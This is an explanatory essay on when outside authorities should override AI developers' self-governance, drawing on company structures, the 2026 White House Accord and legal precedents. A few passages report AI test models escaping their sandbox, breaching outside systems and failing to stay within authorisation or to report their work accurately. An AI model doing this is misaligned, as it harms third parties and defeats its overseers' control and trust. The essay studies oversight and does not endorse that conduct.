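# When outside authorities should override AI developers' self-governance

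## How AI developers govern themselves and who can overrule them

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. These developers mostly decide for themselves how dangerous their models are and whether to train or release them. A developer's *self-governance* is the set of rules, bodies and procedures it uses to control those decisions. In some circumstances, an outside authority (a regulator, a court, a state attorney general, a government) can *override* a developer by substituting its own decision for the developer's or by replacing the body that makes the decision.

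Whether an authority should overrule a developer depends a good deal on how well the developer's internal controls work, and in 2026 such controls showed signs of weakness. Over the summer, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, gained internet access and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had also got into outside organisations' systems during tests. PYMNTS reported that some of the affected organisations never noticed.

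### What a developer can stop by itself

AI developers' self-governance starts with a *safety framework*, a published policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards the company must have in place. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own version, the Preparedness Framework. According to *Path to Astra*, a model at that level that has suitable tools and access can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack through them, with no need for step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation, which required the company to add stronger safeguards. A framework can therefore delay a release until the safeguards are in place.

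A company that writes its own framework can also rewrite it, so the framework binds the company only for as long as the company wants it to. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical blog essay, traces how Anthropic revised its policy. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced fairly clear numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. Within a week, SaferAI, an independent group that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced the commitment to pause with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, recurring risk reports and outside expert review in certain cases. The essay points out that each loosening came at a higher company valuation. This pattern may reflect commercial motives, but a developer might also have honest reasons to revise thresholds that it wrote before anyone knew how to measure them.

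Internal safety teams run the tests and apply the framework. When executives back them, they can stop both releases and training, even at real commercial cost. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about the work it had done. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only once it was confident of having additional safeguards (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, 2026).

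The same company also provides evidence for the other side. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and notes that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Safety staff work for the people they may need to stop, so management decides how much force their objections have.

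Outside evaluators don't report to the company's management, but they usually have no power to stop the company either. They test a model or check whether the company's controls work, then report what they find. Their access varies widely. The closest kind is the *embedded evaluator*, who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the company's share-offering filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, but treats its other proposals for slowing development as steps the whole industry would have to take together. An embedded evaluator may see a problem early, but whether the developer then stops depends on who receives the report and what that person is required to do about it.

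Above the staff sits the board of directors, often with a committee for safety. OpenAI has the stronger version on paper. Its Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, oversees safety practices across the whole company, and the OpenAI Foundation has added to it Paul Christiano, who came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The committee belongs to the Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, and Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from an advocacy coalition that follows OpenAI's restructuring, counts among the nonprofit's rights the power to halt the release of a model. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of two, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

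The last element is ownership. Ordinary shareholders elect a board and expect it to make money, so OpenAI and Anthropic have given someone else control over board seats.

At OpenAI, the Foundation can overrule the business, OpenAI Group. It appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) lists the provisions of the restructuring agreements, including one that requires the business to consider only the mission of benefiting humanity when it makes safety and security decisions. The company settled its structure after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so outside authorities have already influenced the body meant to govern the business. The two boards aren't completely separate, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sits on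 the Foundation's board.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company under Delaware law whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, whom Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as having no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. On most other matters, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

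It is unclear how much the Trust could stop. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly; it would have to change the directors and wait for them to act. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. The forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted the board seats in early October, before the share offering. The Trust was entitled to four of the seven seats, but one of its four was vacant. That left three directors on each side, with the chief executive breaking ties, so the Trust had no actual majority that month. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check what it would take to dissolve the Trust.

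The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts this arrangement with that of SpaceX, which now owns xAI and concentrated power in Elon Musk when it sold shares to the public.

These ownership structures are also slow. A trust or foundation that can replace directors may change a company's course over months. Stopping a training run immediately requires the safety team, the executives or a committee with the power to halt it.

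### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 six companies made a version of these arrangements into a joint promise. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's new term for AI) together with Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should establish:

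1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes what is wrong.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls from outside.
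4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company deals with the problems they find.

The design seems sensible and would be familiar to anyone who has worked in a bank, but its four layers cover only watching, checking and fixing. None sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. The Accord carries no penalties, and companies need not publish their audit results, as PYMNTS points out. It also establishes no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the six companies could each hire a different auditor and apply a different standard, at least until the regular meetings they have promised produce a shared approach.

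Trump called the pact "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The pact's text is compatible with both readings, since it says that codifying the steps in law may make sense over time (Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text).

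On 3 December administration officials met the signatories, and the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. These dates make the Accord somewhat more useful to an outsider than it was in September, when it had none. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, though the answer won't show whether the auditor found anything.

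### How much of the rule-making is public

The Accord is *self-regulation*, in which an industry sets and enforces its own rules, with or without a public supervisor. Self-governance refers to one company controlling itself. The degree of self-regulation affects what an authority can do when things go wrong.

A single developer's safety framework is the most voluntary arrangement, since the developer can amend it alone. Joint pledges are a little firmer because a company that breaks one does so in front of its peers and the president who brokered it. The Accord is a joint pledge, as are the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in July and September 2023. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) cites those commitments as the Accord's forerunners.

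The federal government's own review of new models is harder to classify. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which officials can examine frontier models before release. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still urging the president to publish the framework. The government takes part in the review, but developers may in principle decline it, and outsiders cannot read its terms.

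Publicly supervised self-regulation provides stronger oversight, usually through a *self-regulatory organisation*, an industry body whose rules bind its members and which a public agency can correct or back with its own enforcement. American stockbrokers work under such a body. Frontier AI has no equivalent, although new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors move some way towards public supervision of auditing. In the strongest form of oversight, the state writes the rules itself. Crowell & Moring report that several American states now require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, that Illinois requires safety audits, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same elements. The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act.

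Wong's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* fairly describes the trade-offs of moving along this scale. Self-regulation can be quick and inventive, and lawyers and doctors in many countries regulate themselves well, but it tends to favour the largest firms, which can afford to shape it. Wong worries most that governments turn industry norms into law, fixing in place rules that companies wrote for their own purposes. If Congress later codified the Accord's four layers, for example, it would be adopting a text that the regulated companies had already found comfortable enough to sign.

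OpenAI has gone further and drafted a blueprint for federal rules that includes severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate". A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint presents its obligations as a list, when they are really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. That seems right, and it applies to the Accord too, because an audit can't be very informative until the auditor has a standard to audit against.

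### What counts as an override

Governments often act against companies without overriding their self-governance. If a developer advertises an agent that never exceeds its instructions, but the agent does exceed them, a consumer-protection agency can investigate and order the company to stop making the claim. This is ordinary law enforcement. The company broke a rule that applies to any seller, and it still decides for itself whether to release its next model. In June 2026, by contrast, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Whether or not it was justified, this was an override because the government's decision about release replaced the company's.

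A government's choice of supplier is different again. If a ministry declines to buy a developer's models, or buys only from developers that pass certain audits (presumably the idea behind OpenAI's procurement gate), it is deciding what to use on its own computers, and the developer may still sell to everyone else.

Enforcement and purchasing can't always be separated cleanly from overrides. A false-advertising lawsuit becomes an override if it ends in a settlement that requires the company to get approval before each release. A government that tells all its contractors to drop a developer is doing more than choosing what to buy for itself. A useful way to tell the difference is to ask who will make the risky decision next time. Enforcement also doesn't always push developers towards caution. Private plaintiffs have brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace"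 AI development, and Crowell & Moring warn that the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise the same concern.

The table lists the main authorities and how far each can intervene in a developer's decisions. Some of these powers are used for ordinary enforcement and count as an override only when the resulting order replaces the company's own choice.

| Authority | Legal hook | Decision it can reach |
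|---|---|---|
| European Commission | EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Whether a model stays on the EU market, and with what safeguards |
| US Commerce Department | Export-control law | Who may receive a model, which can force its withdrawal |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | What a developer tells and does to consumers; orders can bind its later conduct |
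| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities law | What a developer discloses to investors, including about risk and oversight |
| State attorneys general | Charity law, consumer protection, state AI statutes | How a charity-controlled developer restructures; whether a developer meets state duties |
| Courts | Private, shareholder and government lawsuits; review of official orders | Damages and injunctions against a developer; also whether an authority's override stands |

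Some of these powers are already in use. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies that will probably compel documents and executives' testimony, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Ferguson also helps lead a federal task force that is considering how existing liability law might apply to AI developers. The Accord could matter here despite its lack of penalties, because deception cases are typically based on a company's broken public promises. No court has yet tested whether the Accord could support such a case.

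The public has limited means of enforcing the companies' stated missions. Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to weigh the public benefit, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. Someone harmed by a model would have to sue on other grounds.

Most of the American legal grounds for intervening also apply to selling a model, exporting it or making statements about it. They are poorly suited to decisions about training a model or using it inside the company, and the break-outs of summer 2026 happened during testing, before any customer was involved.

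## Telling a structural failure from a disagreement

An authority considering an override has usually just seen a developer make a decision it dislikes, which is weak evidence about the developer's self-governance. The decision may reflect a *policy disagreement*, in which the controls worked and the developer made a reasonable choice that the authority would not have made. Or it may come from a *structural failure*, a lasting defect in the controls meant to catch and correct dangerous decisions. Officials who treat every disagreement as a structural failure end up running the company. If they mistake a structural failure for a disagreement, they may get one decision reversed while the company remains just as likely to make another dangerous one.

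Judges and legislators have distinguished structural failure from disagreement for town councils, company boards, stock exchanges and national courts. Much of their reasoning also applies to AI developers, although no statute makes the distinction for them.

### The minister and the grammar schools

Tameside, a borough near Manchester, had five grammar schools, which chose their pupils by ability. In 1975 its Labour council proposed to end selection, and the education secretary approved the plan. The Conservatives campaigned to keep the grammar schools, won the council on 6 May 1976 and told the government they would postpone the change.

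The minister, Frederick Mulley, thought it was too late to change plans before the school year began in September. The Education Act 1944 let him give directions to a council if he was "satisfied" that it was acting "unreasonably", and on 11 June he directed Tameside to carry out the old plan. The council resisted, and by the start of August the dispute had gone through three courts and the minister had lost.

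In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976), the House of Lords read "unreasonably" narrowly. Lord Diplock limited it to conduct that "no sensible authority acting with due appreciation of its responsibilities" would have chosen. He reasoned that discretion means a right to choose between courses on which reasonable people differ. Lord Wilberforce added that the minister could not use his power to intervene to make a council drop a policy because he disagreed with it. The minister's lawyers accepted that, so they had to argue that the council's plan was unworkable in the time left.

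The judges went through his facts one by one. The department had pointed to teaching appointments, building contracts and course planning, and Lord Wilberforce described these points as "completely exploded". That left the selection of pupils for 240 grammar-school places, out of more than 3,000 children leaving primary school. The department called the council's plan to use school reports, records and interviews "improvised", though Lancashire had done much the same for years. One experienced selector testified that a panel of twenty teachers could fill the places in a week. A former chief education officer thought the job would take twelve weeks, and several teachers' unions were refusing to help. The judges didn't have to decide whose estimate was best, because a reasonable council could still adopt an imperfect procedure.

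Viscount Dilhorne found it odd that the minister, Mulley, objected to the quality of the selection for 240 places when the plan he preferred involved no selection at all. Mulley had also given no visible weight to the disruption his own plan would cause. At one school due to become a sixth-form college, builders had laid only the foundations of the extension, and many of the library's books would have had to go into cardboard boxes. Nobody accused Mulley of bad faith. He seems to have sincerely mistaken a policy disagreement for an administrative failure, which is more worrying than bad faith for anyone designing an override.

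Under Lord Diplock's test, the ruling also required the minister to ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to find out what he needed to answer it. Mulley told the Commons the next day that he accepted the decision without reservation (Hansard, 1976). Judges can get facts wrong too, especially in a hurry. That December, a member complained in the Commons that Lord Wilberforce had misstated when some of the schools received approval (Hansard, 1976). The dates don't affect the legal test, but a court that reviewed an AI regulator's technical findings as quickly would risk making similar errors.

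The analogy is weaker because voters elected Tameside's council, whereas the public does not elect an AI developer's board. Lord Wilberforce called the council's election vital, because people who voted for grammar schools had accepted some disruption in return. Most of the people whom a bad AI release would hurt had no say in it. A developer therefore has less claim to deference than Tameside had, but it still has some, because it usually knows its models better than officials do and because a company is free to run its business until a law limits that freedom.

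### Directors who choose badly and directors who never look

Delaware company law governs many large American companies, and the state's courts have spent decades distinguishing bad decisions from bad oversight. Under the *business judgment rule*, judges examine how a board reached a decision, not whether it was wise. They uphold the decision unless they can find no rational business purpose for it, according to *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule*. The law firm Simpson Thacher, citing an earlier Delaware case, says this deference ends if the directors had a personal interest or lacked independence, acted in bad faith, had no rational purpose, or followed a grossly negligent process.

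The rule protects actions but not omissions, as Open Casebook's *Marchand v. Barnhill (Del. 2019)* explains. A board that never looked at a risk has made no decision for the judges to respect. Delaware covers that situation with a duty of oversight, named after the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996).

Caremark was a health-care company that paid doctors, some of whom then referred patients to it. After a four-year federal investigation, it pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million to settle the affair. Shareholders sued the directors. Chancellor Allen thought it very unlikely that the directors had breached any duty. The company had an internal audit plan and a guide to contracts with doctors, which lawyers usually reviewed each year. Its outside auditor had found no material weakness in its controls. The board's failure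 to predict how badly things would turn out did not imply that it had neglected its job, and neither did the size of the payments.

Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court's *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) confirmed the standard. Directors are liable for poor oversight if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, they must have known that they weren't doing their duty. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million because employees had not reported suspicious transactions, including some by two men running a Ponzi scheme. The court ruled for the directors and said the shareholders were trying to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith". The bank had a compliance officer who briefed the directors every year, a department of nineteen people and a board committee that reviewed the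 programme each quarter.

Regulators had also examined AmSouth and reached a harsher conclusion. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit, found that the board and management had not adequately overseen the programme. The Federal Reserve and Alabama's banking department ordered the bank to improve the programme and bring in an independent consultant.

The two results are compatible. The shareholders wanted to hold directors personally liable, and Delaware sets a very high bar for that, partly so that qualified people will still agree to sit on boards. The regulators wanted a working system. An authority deciding whether to override an AI developer is in a position more like the regulators'. It can use Delaware's distinction between choosing badly and failing to look without having to prove bad faith.

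The cases that shareholders have won show more clearly what failing to look means in practice. *Marchand v. Barnhill*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 2019, concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker whose products carried listeria in 2015, killing three people. Because the case was at an early stage, the judges had to assume that the shareholder's allegations were true. According to the complaint, inspectors had been finding faults in Blue Bell's plants since 2009, and the company received ten positive tests for listeria in 2014. The board's minutes for that year contain no discussion of listeria, though the directors did hear that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board had no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to pass safety reports up to it.

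The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections. Chief Justice Strine answered that these showed only that managers were nominally following standard rules. A board has to make an honest attempt to learn about the company's central risks. He stressed that the court was examining only whether the board had tried to set up a monitoring system, not how well one had worked. That limit explains why so many suits fail. The court's footnotes cite dismissed claims over the deaths of General Motors customers and Citigroup's loss of billions on subprime mortgages.

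Two years later, the Delaware Court of Chancery issued *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), a ruling that followed the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft in October 2018 and March 2019. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) places it among several rulings that exposed independent directors to possible personal liability after product-safety disasters. Boeing's board had five standing committees, and the complaint alleged that none was responsible for aircraft safety. Employees' safety concerns went to an internal Safety Review Board that had no channel to the directors. After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the directors that the plane was safe, and they didn't press him. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, they resolved to delay any investigation of their own.

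The court let the shareholders proceed on both claims, that the directors had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and that they had ignored a warning reported on front pages. The case settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reports, so no trial tested the allegations.

The same shareholders also complained that the board had let Muilenburg retire with stock awards that he would have lost if it had dismissed him for cause. The court rejected that claim because the board could reasonably have thought that a quiet departure would spare Boeing further damage, and judges would not second-guess that decision. The directors were free to make an unpopular decision about pay, but that protection did not extend to a danger they had never arranged to monitor.

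### Taking over from a body that is unable or unwilling to act

Delaware's judges decide whether directors should pay. Two other laws cover something closer to an override, in which an outside body takes over from the one with first responsibility.

The first responsibility for policing American stockbrokers and exchanges lies with self-regulatory organisations, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Section 19(h) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 sets out when the SEC may act against the organisation itself. After giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the SEC must find that the organisation has violated the Act or its own rules, that it "is unable to comply" with them, or that it has failed "without reasonable justification or excuse" to make its members comply. It must also judge that acting would serve the public interest, protect investors or otherwise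 further the Act's purposes. It can then censure the organisation, limit what it does, suspend its registration for up to a year or revoke it. (The SEC relied on this section in 1996 against the National Association of Securities Dealers, the brokers' own regulator.)

None of those grounds covers a rule that the SEC merely thinks unwise. Section 19(c) of the Act lets the SEC change such a rule through public rule-making. Congress therefore gave the SEC separate procedures for an exchange that fails to enforce its rules and for rules the SEC would like to change. AI law doesn't separate the two as clearly, and an official who has only one procedure will be tempted to use it for both.

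The wording on inability is also useful, because an exchange with too few investigators to watch its market may be unable to comply even if all of them are honest and hard-working. The clause about excuses allows for cases where a competent examiner misses a fraud that almost anyone would have missed.

The International Criminal Court has to make a more delicate judgment about whole countries. Under Article 17 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created it, the court must leave a case to a state that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless the state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so. Signs of unwillingness include proceedings meant to shield the suspect, unjustified delay and a lack of independence. A state is unable if its judicial system has wholly or substantially collapsed, or is unavailable, and as a result it can't obtain the accused or the evidence or otherwise can't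 carry out its proceedings. The court can't take a case merely because its judges would have weighed the evidence differently.

In 2013, the ICC's judges kept the case against Saif al-Islam Gaddafi rather than leave it to Libya's courts, partly because a militia in the town of Zintan was holding him and the government could not get him transferred. The same year, they left the case against Abdullah al-Senussi, the former intelligence chief, to the Libyan courts because the government had him in custody and was pursuing the case. Libya's damaged legal system could still try only one of the two men. A developer's safety team can be in a similar position if it reviews every public release conscientiously but has no access to models that another division is still training.

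### Five questions for an AI developer

The five questions below are a synthesis of these laws. No court or legislature has adopted them as a set.

1. *Is there a control for this risk?* Blue Bell's managers told the directors about operations but hardly anything about food safety. A developer might test thoroughly for advice on chemical weapons and have nothing that would detect a model breaking out of its test environment. Delaware's judges expect more of a board when a risk is "mission critical", and an authority should likewise care most about gaps that could lead to grave harm.

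2. *Can its operators stop the business?* Delaware's duty is mainly about getting information to the board. This question draws instead on the ideas of inability in section 19(h) and Article 17. The people who run the control need access, staff and time, and they need either the power to halt a release or training run or a fast route to someone who has it. A company could build all four layers of the White House Accord and still have nobody in that position.

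3. *Was it used and followed?* Section 19(h) covers organisations that have rules and don't enforce them, and Article 17 covers trials held for show. At a developer, the equivalents would be tests that staff skipped, thresholds that managers moved after seeing the results, and reviewers who received a reassuring summary in place of the data.

4. *Are faults found and corrected?* Every control misses things, so one miss proves little. Caremark tightened its contracts and approval rules while investigators were still at work. Boeing's directors had a crashed aircraft in front of them and put off asking why.

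5. *Would the defect survive a change of people or the reversal of one decision?* Chancellor Allen wrote of a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. A practical way to look for one is to imagine that the executive responsible has left, or that the company has withdrawn the disputed model, and then consider whether the same thing could happen again next quarter. Section 19(h) makes a related distinction by letting the SEC remove an individual officer without touching the organisation's registration.

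If the control exists, has force, was followed and gets repaired when it fails, the authority has a policy disagreement with the company, however strongly it objects. One bad answer on any of these points is enough to indicate a defect. The last question then distinguishes a structural failure from a lapse, which the company can fix by dismissing someone or correcting one decision.

### One release decision, two verdicts

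Larkfield, an invented developer, wants to release a model that can find security flaws in the software that runs water plants. In testing, the model's safeguards blocked 97 of every 100 dangerous requests. Larkfield releases it. The regulator thinks 97 is too low and would have waited for 99. The table gives two versions of what happened inside the company.

| Question | First version | Second version |
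|---|---|---|
| Is there a control for this risk? | Yes. A year-old rule requires safeguards to block at least 95 in 100 | Yes, but the rule required 99 until nine days before release, when the head of product changed it to 95 |
| Can its operators stop the business? | The safety committee can block a release, and did so in the spring | The committee can only advise the head of product |
| Was it used and followed? | All seven members read the full results; two dissented in writing | Members received a one-page summary that left out the worst results |
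| Are faults found and corrected? | Engineers closed a hole in the previous model within four days and added it to the tests | Testers reported the same hole in the last two models, and it is still open |
| Would the defect survive a change of people or the reversal of one decision? | There is no defect to survive | Yes. The head of product has resigned, and the successor can change the rule in the same way |

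The model, the test score and the release are the same in both versions. In the first, the regulator is in Mulley's position and has no structural failure to repair, because seven informed people considered the danger and might have decided the other way. The regulator would have sided with the two dissenters. It can publish its reasons, press Larkfield to reconsider or ask for a law that requires 99.

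The second version has a structural failure even if the model never hurts anyone. The failure would remain if Larkfield gave in and delayed the release until the safeguards blocked 99 in 100, because the head of product could lower the figure again for the next model. A regulator that looked only at the score would get the delay but miss this larger problem.

Smaller changes to the facts also matter. Suppose the head of product had broken a written policy by changing the rule, Larkfield's internal auditors had noticed within days, and the company had restored the figure of 99 before release. That would be a lapse, but a fairly encouraging one, because another control caught it. Or suppose the year-old rule in the first version had required safeguards to block only 20 dangerous requests in 100. No sensible developer would adopt that threshold, so it would fall outside the range of reasonable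 disagreement despite the committee's careful procedure, and it would suggest that the control was never a serious one.

### When every developer has the same problem

A developer can do well on all five questions and still take a risk that its own directors would rather avoid. This happens in an *industry-wide failure*, when each developer's controls may work but competition pushes developers to accept more risk than they would if they decided together.

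Suppose each of five developers accepts a 1% chance that its next release will cause a disaster, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If one developer decides to wait, the figure falls only to about 3.9%, and that developer loses customers to the other four. Each board compares its own 1% with the loss of its market and may reasonably go ahead, even though nobody has decided that a combined risk of 4.9% is acceptable.

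The best way to tell a structural failure from a disagreement is to compare companies under the same pressure. Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient rival to Boeing's aircraft in 2010, and according to the complaint, concerns about cost and pilot training later led Boeing's managers to reject a feature that could have detected a faulty sensor reading. Airlines compete hard too, but the complaint named six, including Southwest, Delta and United, that had safety oversight at board level. It also counted twenty safety violations that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had flagged at Boeing between 2000 and 2020, against three at Airbus. The comparison is rough, because airlines don't build aircraft and counts of violations depend partly on where inspectors look, but it suggests that competition didn't prevent Boeing from having a safety committee.

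If one AI developer lacks a control that its competitors keep, the developer is probably at fault. Competition is the more likely cause if they all have the control and loosen the same threshold within a few months. Another clue is whether a developer would accept a stricter limit that also bound its competitors. Any developer can easily say yes, so the answer is stronger evidence if the company has publicly backed a specific, enforceable rule.

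An authority that overrides one developer because of an industry-wide failure may achieve very little, since customers can move to the other four developers, whose models carry the same risk. The problem calls for a rule that applies to every developer. The two kinds of failure can also occur together. In that case, competition explains why a company was tempted to cut its safety checks, but it doesn't excuse the company for having none.

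### Disputes about risk that look like process faults

Almost any disagreement about risk can be restated as a complaint about procedure. An official who would have blocked a release can say that the committee "gave insufficient weight" to cyberattacks, or that its review was "rushed". Officials can do this without realizing it, as in Tameside, where Mulley and his department apparently believed that their objection was about timetables.

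Viscount Dilhorne's observation suggests that the authority should ask whether it would raise the same complaint if the same procedure had produced the decision it wanted. If a two-day review is too short to approve a model, it is presumably too short to reject one. The authority can also try to write down the alleged fault without mentioning the disputed decision. "The committee cannot block a release" still makes sense on its own, but "The committee underestimated the danger" only restates the disagreement.

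These checks reduce the problem without removing it. Somebody still has to decide which risks are serious enough to need a control and how quickly a company should correct a fault, and people who fear AI more will set stricter standards. Delaware's courts mostly avoid such judgments by looking at whether the board tried to oversee the risks, but a company may be able to pass that test on paper. Boeing's presentations to its board listed safety as an "enduring value", and its lawyers cited them as evidence of oversight. The court wasn't persuaded, but a company that had added a committee and a quarterly agenda item would have been much harder to sue, even if its aircraft were no safer.

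An authority that checks only whether controls exist will therefore be shown committees that may exist only on paper and protect nobody. Checking how well the controls work gives the authority more room to pass off its own preferences as faults. For AI developers, this second risk seems the better one to accept because the purpose is to repair controls that protect the public, provided that the authority has to state the fault independently of the decision and a court can examine its facts.

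### A sound process that chooses catastrophe

A more serious objection is that good procedures don't guarantee tolerable decisions. The first version of Larkfield had an informed committee with real power, and the committee might still have approved something terrible. It would be absurd for a government not to intervene just because the committee had followed its procedures.

The answer is a separate reason for intervening, the *imminent-danger ground*, which rests on the danger itself and requires no finding about governance. Safety law has long included it. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an American inspector who finds an imminent danger must order miners out of the affected area, and doesn't first have to show that the operator broke a rule. The FAA likewise grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, days after the second crash. If it had waited to learn whether Boeing's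 board had a proper safety committee, the planes would have kept flying, since the Delaware ruling on the directors came two and a half years later.

The mining law also has a helpful definition of "imminent", which covers a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can fix it. The time available for a remedy matters more than the date of the expected harm. If this definition applied to AI, a company about to publish a dangerous model for anyone to download could create an imminent danger even if the first attack were months away, because nobody can recall the copies. The same model on the company's own servers might not qualify, since the company could switch it off.

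Accepting this ground lets officials replace a developer's reasonable judgment about risk with their own, which the House of Lords refused to let Mulley do. The dispute over acceptable risk also becomes a dispute over whether a danger is imminent, and officials who can't find a structural failure may be tempted to declare an emergency. The ground therefore needs narrow limits. The harm must be grave, and the evidence must concern the particular model rather than AI in general. The order should last only as long as the danger does, and it should leave the developer's board and committees alone, since nobody has found anything wrong with them. An authority also needs enough technical skill to judge the danger for itself, because it can't rely on signs of bad governance to know where to look.

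Some dangerous choices give an authority no ground for an override. Suppose a developer with excellent controls decides, after full and honest debate, to train a model whose dangers it expects to emerge over several years. The decision involves no structural failure, and the danger is not imminent while there is time to deal with it. The choice may still be terrible, and an authority that thinks so should ask the legislature for a limit that binds every developer.

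## Gathering evidence about a developer's governance

A developer holds most of the evidence about whether its controls exist, constrain its decisions and get repaired when they fail. For example, only insiders know whether the safety team's last objection reached the board, even if the company's safety framework is public. Investigations usually start with public material, which is easy to obtain, though the developer controls most of it. Officials then use it to decide whom to interview and which documents to demand.

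State law determines much of what a developer must disclose before anyone investigates. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the reporting duties in California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* summarises two further California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Nine days later, his *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) brought forward some of their deadlines.

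| Law | Main duties | Dates | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, send the state quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Similar duties, plus registration with the state; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
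| SB 813 (California) | The state designates expert auditors, called independent verification organisations; developers have no duty to hire one | Criteria due by 1 January 2028, now 1 May 2027 | An auditor can lose its designation |
| AB 1405 (California) | AI auditors register with the state and follow independence rules | Ban on unregistered auditors from 1 January 2029; key work on the registry due by 1 December 2027 | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |

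SB 53's fines are small for companies that earn billions. The law probably matters more because it makes it illegal for a developer not to follow its own framework. California's attorney general can act on such a violation without proving that the company deceived a customer.

### Frameworks, risk reports and scorecards

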